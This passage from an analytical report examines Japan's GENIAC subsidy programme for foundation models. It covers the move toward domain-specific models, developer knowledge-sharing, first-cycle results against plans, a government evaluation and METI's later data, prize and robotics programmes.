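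Fujitsu, the only large established company among the ten, wanted to make language models reliable enough for law, finance and medicine. Fujitsu (2024) planned two models that work with knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked items. The first would turn documents such as regulations into a graph. The second would search the graph for facts relevant to a question and reason from them to an answer. To save time, Fujitsu meant to train one common model on matching pairs of text and graphs, then tune it separately for each task.

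Only Turing's project was tied to a single industry. Fujitsu and Stockmark aimed at business users across many sectors, and most of the others were building general models. This mix is close to what METI had expected in September 2023.

### From general to specialised models

The second cycle shifted toward specialized models. At its opening event in October 2024 (METI, 2024), about a dozen of the 20 developers presented models for a particular field. EQUES was working on pharmaceuticals, NABLAS on food and retail, and Ubitus and Deepreneur on tourism. Two companies had projects for the anime industry. Humanome Lab planned a model of gene activity with 300 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the general models that Stockmark and Preferred Elements had proposed eight months earlier.

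Returning developers moved towards cheaper models. Preferred Elements, which had built a 100-billion-parameter model in the first cycle, now wanted a 30-billion-parameter model that would cost over 90% less to run. ABEJA turned to making models smaller so that it could adapt them to particular tasks.

There were commercial reasons to favour specialised models. ARC Watching, a bulletin from the Asahi Kasei group, used Fujitsu's selection in July 2024 as an example of Japanese companies pursuing such models. It argued that general models often needed more computing power and money than a business task justified, and that NTT and NEC were already selling compact ones. A small Japanese developer also has a better chance against foreign competitors if it has data that they lack, such as records from Japanese shops or hospitals.

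METI and NEDO also changed the criteria. By March 2025 they had removed the separate rules for newcomers and specialised models, along with the statement that performance and openness mattered most. They still did not require openness. In 2026 they began giving extra points for trials with outside users, which they had previously only preferred, and more points for a trial with a company abroad. They also asked every developer to share what know-how it could, for example in a blog post or a talk. Developers had to share something, but it did not have to include models, code or data, and it was much less than the most open teams of 2024 had offered.

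Most of the 16 projects that METI announced in June 2026 have titles that name a specific use. According to NEDO's *「ポスト 5G 情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデルの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*, Asilla is working on using video to prevent crime, Direava on predicting what will happen next during surgery, Spectee on disaster response and newmo on self-driving taxis. ABEJA, which set out in 2024 to build a general language model, is now developing an AI agent for car maintenance. Sakana AI has one of the broader projects, an agent suited to Japanese institutions, customs and working language.

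METI now calls the scheme the "Domain-Specific Model Development Program". It supports robot models separately, and Turing has moved to that programme.

The shift may have happened because reviewers came to prefer specialised proposals, or because developers stopped submitting general ones as foreign models improved. A list of rejected proposals would help show how much each contributed, but NEDO publishes only the winners. Either way, METI gave up some of what it had wanted from general models in 2023. A team that builds a car-repair model learns a good deal about AI, but its work is less useful to a drug-discovery team than work on a general model would be.

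## The developer community and what the first cycle produced

METI could pay for compute for only ten developers in the first cycle, so it added a developer community to the subsidy to spread what they learned. At the kickoff on 9 February 2024, METI told the first seven developers that companies which were essentially rivals needed to share knowledge. It wanted to raise the level of model development across Japan, including at companies it had not chosen.

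A company that has spent two weeks finding out why its training run failed has little commercial reason to tell a competitor the cause. Sharing makes more sense if its main competitors are abroad, and if the state has paid for the GPUs.

METI set up two groups. The first was for the selected developers, who discussed their development environments and efficient ways to test models. The second opened in March 2024 and also admitted companies that had not won support. Developers asked questions and held discussions on Slack, and the organisers collected the most useful lessons in Notion. METI planned talks by global technology companies, starting with Google's model developers that spring, and events to match developers with users and data holders. It also hoped the community would identify regulations that hindered the use of AI and recommend changes.

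The research plan called for a support contractor to run all this. METI (2024), in its account of an October 2024 trade fair, named Boston Consulting Group as the firm that supports GENIAC's management, which fits that role. The firm was still involved in March 2026, when NEDO (2026) listed a Boston Consulting Group e-mail address as the contact for a GENIAC prize. Boston Consulting Group had also produced the estimate of 18 trillion yen in labour savings, so it helped both to make the economic case for the programme and to run it. This makes outside evaluation more valuable.

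### Duties after selection

In the research plan of November 2023, METI required developers who received funding to take an active part in the community and to cooperate as fully as possible when it asked for information about their models. They had to submit large language models for performance evaluation, and other kinds of models where possible. Each developer also set its own target for showing that its model had a clear advantage by international standards.

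METI banned developers from using the evaluation data in standard benchmarks, and named Jaster, MMLU and MT-Bench. Jaster is a collection of Japanese language tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of school and professional subjects. MT-Bench has open-ended questions with follow-ups, and another AI model usually grades the answers.

The ban matters because a benchmark's few thousand questions are a sample of the much larger number that users might ask. Suppose a model can answer half of all such questions, but has memorised the answers to 30% of those in the test. It gets that 30% right and half of the remaining 70%, so it scores 65%. On new questions, it would score only about 50%.

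Such a ban is hard to enforce. Test questions circulate on the internet, so a developer can collect them by accident while gathering web pages. A developer that starts from a foreign model often cannot check what data the original maker trained it on. Developers can also train on exercises that closely resemble the test without copying it, which may raise the score more than it improves the model's general ability.

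### Four plans and their results

The developers presented their results on 10 September 2024, less than a month after the cycle ended. The table compares four developers' results with their plans.

| Developer | Plan in February 2024 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Informatics | An open model with 175 billion parameters | A model with 172 billion parameters, still in training |
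| Preferred Elements | A 100-billion-parameter model for text, images and sound; tests towards one trillion | A 100-billion-parameter model with high scores in Japanese; a technical basis for larger models |
| University of Tokyo | Open models with varied Japanese skills | Seven 10-billion-parameter models and one larger "8×8B" model |
| Stockmark | A 100-billion-parameter model that suppresses at least 90% of hallucinations | A 100-billion-parameter model that suppresses them "significantly" |

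The National Institute of Informatics came close to its planned model size but ran out of time to finish training. Its director, Sadao Kurohashi, said that training would continue after access to Google's machines ended (METI, 2024). Six months was a short time to train a model of this size, and a score from the end of the cycle would have measured a partly trained model.

Stockmark built the model it had promised, training it from scratch on 48 nodes. The training data combined public datasets with 305 billion tokens of other text, including business material the company had collected. But in METI's account of the September event, Stockmark gave no percentage to compare with its 90% target for hallucinations.

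Preferred Elements had five goals: to train the 100-billion-parameter model, teach it to follow instructions, add images, add sound, and test training at one trillion parameters. By 13 May 2024 it had finished the first goal, and the model scored 0.71 out of 1 on Jaster when given four worked examples with each question. The interim report published by METI shows that the company had to revise its image goal because the publisher of LAION, a very large collection of captioned images, had withdrawn the collection.

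After instruction training, the model beat models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families on Jaster, both with four examples and with none, according to NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*. This was an achievement for a Japanese company in 2024, but it only showed how well the model performed in Japanese. NEDO used a selection of Jaster categories specific to GENIAC, so the result is not directly comparable with Jaster scores published elsewhere.

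METI's English report on the kickoff lists the University of Tokyo's planned model sizes as 14 to 50 million parameters, which would be tiny for a language model. "Million" is almost certainly an error for "billion", since NEDO lists the finished models at 10 billion and 8×8 billion parameters, the latter being a mixture of experts.

The university also organised its work differently from the others. It put about 200 of the roughly 700 people who had completed its language model course into seven teams. Each team built a 10-billion-parameter model, and the best team went on to build the larger one. That model scored 76 on JGLUE, a set of Japanese comprehension tests, and beat GPT-3.5-turbo, though OpenAI had by then released much stronger models. The university reported results close to those of existing models on the Nejumi Leaderboard, a public ranking that includes writing and conversation.

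ELYZA, one of the three later developers, had planned a mixture of experts but took a cheaper approach. In September it reported that it had enlarged and tuned existing models such as Llama, and that the result surpassed GPT-4. For a good score in Japanese, adapting a foreign model was evidently competitive with training one from scratch. The case for training from scratch therefore depended on the skills that developers gained by doing it.

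### "Rivaling global standards"

Preferred Networks' *PFE to Develop 100B Multimodal Foundation Model* (2024) announced that its subsidiary Preferred Elements would only test pre-training at the trillion-parameter scale. According to the interim report, the test was to take about a month, from mid-July to 15 August, to work out a mixture-of-experts method and check its performance. In October 2024 METI's Takuya Watanabe overstated this plan when he listed large foundation models with over one trillion parameters, "rivaling global standards", among the first cycle's achievements.

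A rough calculation shows how far a month could go. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. The largest request that METI allowed in the first call was 100 nodes, or 800 H100 GPUs. Daisuke Okanohara (2024), who heads Preferred Elements, reported that the group's earlier training had used 41% of its GPUs' theoretical speed. At that rate, 800 H100s perform about 8.5 × 10²³ operations in 30 days:

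8.5 × 10²³ / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 140 billion tokens

The group had trained a model with only 13 billion parameters on ten times as much text, 1.4 trillion tokens. A mixture of experts needs fewer operations per token, so it could have processed several times more text with the same compute. Even so, a month was long enough to learn how to train such a model but too short to finish one that could compete with the best.

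METI's claim is easier to defend for the 100-billion-parameter models, if "global standards" means Japanese language tests. In slides for a 2026 review, METI said GENIAC had produced a 100-billion-parameter model, built from scratch, that surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese, but it did not name the test. Most of the available scores come from the developers or the agencies that funded them. The Nejumi results are the closest to an independent check, and they support the more modest claim that the Tokyo model was about as good as existing ones.

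The developers soon surpassed some of these scores. In the second cycle, Preferred Elements and its parent built an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 0.63 on JMMLU, a Japanese counterpart of MMLU, according to NEDO. The earlier 100-billion-parameter model had scored 0.57. The improvement took about a year and came largely from better training data.

### Did the know-how spread?

The best record of developers helping one another comes from an online meeting on 21 May 2024. ABEJA told the others that its loss, which measures a model's errors during training, had gradually turned into "not a number", meaning the calculation had failed. It solved the problem by changing how the computer stored numbers. The old format, fp16, cannot hold values above about 65,000. The new one, bf16, takes up the same space and is less precise, but covers a far wider range. ABEJA also reported communication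 errors and failed nodes, and asked anyone with similar problems to get in touch.

At first, Stockmark's model learned more slowly than expected, so the company raised the share of Japanese text in the second half of training. Stockmark also advised the other developers to decide in advance what to do when a node failed. Turing warned that models and data "do not scale easily" and recommended starting small.

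According to METI, ELYZA, Kotoba and Fujitsu attended the same meeting. Their development period began three days later. With less than three months of compute, they had the most to gain from avoiding other developers' mistakes. METI did not report whether any of them changed its plans as a result.

In September the developers voted on which of their colleagues had contributed most. They gave a knowledge-sharing award to Preferred Elements and a community award to Yusuke Oda of the National Institute of Informatics. The votes are better evidence of useful contributions than METI's own praise, because the voters were competitors who knew whether the advice had helped.

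Published work could reach people outside the first group. The University of Tokyo released all eight models with their code, datasets and development records, and explained its methods in blog posts and videos. Turing published its model and datasets. ABEJA had also promised to publish code, models and know-how, according to METI's summary of the selected projects, *LLMの社会実装に向けた特化型モデルの元となる汎化的LLMに関する研究開発*.

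The clearest cases of reuse in the second cycle were companies using their own earlier models. Preferred Elements used its first-cycle model to produce 100 billion tokens of high-quality training data, and Turing used an earlier model to generate synthetic data, according to GENIAC. But when Stockmark began work on a second 100-billion-parameter model, it found too little knowledge about how to get good results at that size, although both it and Preferred Elements had trained such a model in the first cycle. By January 2025 it had solved the problem through its own trial with a smaller model. Perhaps the companies had not shared their most valuable lessons, or had not learned enough from a single training run each.

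The programme's results in training people are more convincing. The Tokyo project ended with 229 team members and a wider development community of over 3,000. The team members had already taken a course, but the project gave them practice on a large cluster, which few courses offer. The number who later built models elsewhere would be a better measure of the programme than any benchmark score from 2024.

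METI also continued to match developers with users and investors. An event in January 2025 had 30 companies and about 160 participants, and another in May had 18 selected companies and about 120 other participants (METI, 2026). Attendance shows interest, but it doesn't show whether the events led to sales. A data project led by SoftBank was more concrete, with plans to collect over a million pieces of data from about 30,000 people and to work with Stockmark, Kotoba and others on using them.

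### The official review

In June 2026 a working group of METI's Industrial Structure Council published an interim evaluation of the post-5G programme. Its members gave the programme high marks, averaging 2.4 to 2.8 out of 3 on eight criteria. The marks are weak evidence of how GENIAC performed, however, because most of the programme's money had gone to Rapidus, a company trying to make advanced chips in Japan.

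According to METI's figures for the review, 22 projects in the group that contains GENIAC had met their targets, 28 were on schedule and 7 were late or had missed their targets. GENIAC accounted for 53 of these 57 projects. The other four, which concern quantum computing, efficient AI hardware and robot data, were all on schedule, so the seven late or unsuccessful projects appear to be GENIAC's. The post-5G programme as a whole had only twelve such projects out of 115. METI blamed missed targets on outside causes such as world events. The figures cover three GENIAC calls, so they do not give a success rate for the first cycle.

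A few failures are not a bad sign in a programme that asks for ambitious targets, but what the targets measure is a bigger problem. Atsushi Akisawa, a member of the working group, argued that METI should judge the programme by gains in technical level and competitiveness rather than by the share of projects that met their own goals. Emiko Hamada, another member, wanted to see the outside experts' assessments. METI replied that the experts had considered international technical standards, but that their reviews would stay confidential because they contained sensitive company information.

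### What the subsidy can take credit for

Several of the winners had already built models. Preferred Networks had trained its 13-billion-parameter model in 2023 on 480 GPUs of the public ABCI computer, in just under a month. Stockmark had released a model of the same size, and ELYZA had built one with 70 billion parameters two months before METI and NEDO announced its award. Sharing had also begun before GENIAC. The National Institute of Informatics had started an open study group, LLM-jp, in May 2023, and the group was already publishing its models, data and failures.

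The subsidy probably helped most by letting developers build larger models sooner. Preferred Elements and Stockmark went from 13 billion to 100 billion parameters within a year. At METI's provisional price, Stockmark's 48 nodes would have cost about 4 billion yen for six months, and few start-ups would have spent that much of their own money on a model with uncertain sales. Without the subsidy, they might still have built smaller models, or adapted foreign ones as ELYZA did, and spent the money saved on staff or products.

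NEDO could estimate the subsidy's effect by comparing how many models developers that narrowly won and narrowly lost went on to release, how many engineers they hired and how much they earned, since the two groups should have been similar at the start. But rejected applicants could join the community's wider group. If they learned a lot there, the gap between winners and losers would shrink, and the subsidy would look less effective because METI's plan for sharing had worked. With only ten winners, the estimate would be rough in any case.

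### From one subsidy to several programmes

By autumn 2026, METI was running GENIAC as a group of programmes. It still supports specialised models, but it also awards prizes and pays for robot models, datasets and ways of making company data usable by AI. The community continues on Slack and in seminars, though organisers now screen applicants.

The turn to data came because developers had already used much of the text on the public web, which made companies' own records more valuable. According to government slides published by MAFF, the agriculture ministry, such "on-site" data makes up 60% of all data in circulation worldwide. METI announced nine one-year projects on preparing data of this kind in *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026). Stockmark, which used its first award to build a very large language model, now takes part in this programme.

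METI announced two projects on robot models at the same time, for uses such as self-driving vehicles, drones and ships. The projects can run for up to three years, and the robot programme pays for machinery and staff as well as compute. Developers in the first cycle got six months at most and had to pay their own engineers.

Prizes let METI avoid picking a developer in advance. It names a problem and pays whoever solves it best, but entrants bear the cost of failure, which favours those that already have money. The first GENIAC-PRIZE offered 800 million yen in total for work on factory know-how, customer support, government reviews such as patent examination, and AI safety. METI's *GENIAC-PRIZE 2026 to be Launched as an AI Contest* (2026) describes a second contest offering up to 630 million yen, with two themes and no longer a separate one for safety. One theme concerns the work of essential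 workers. In the other, students build an open model for machines in the physical world, and METI will give them up to 400 million yen of compute.

METI made its largest commitment to model development outside these contests and short grants. In June 2026 it promised 387.3 billion yen over five years for a project to build a foundation model for robots, led by Noetra, the company founded by SoftBank and others, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. This is about 41 times the combined budget of the first cycle's two calls. Noetra and AIST plan to release a first model as early as fiscal 2026 and an improved one every year.

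The project fills a gap that GENIAC left as it moved towards specialised models, since many of those models are built on foreign ones. NEDO's project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, links this dependence to a growing digital trade deficit. Noetra is to begin with language and reasoning, then add images, video and sound, and finally model physical space. AIST will do the more exploratory research.

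Engineers from SoftBank and Preferred Networks will work on the project together. The Preferred Networks group trained one of the first cycle's largest models, so some of the experience that METI paid for in 2024 may well carry over. Other developers will benefit too if Noetra publishes its findings quickly, as it plans to. Noetra also intends to release the trained weights during the project, but only within Japan.
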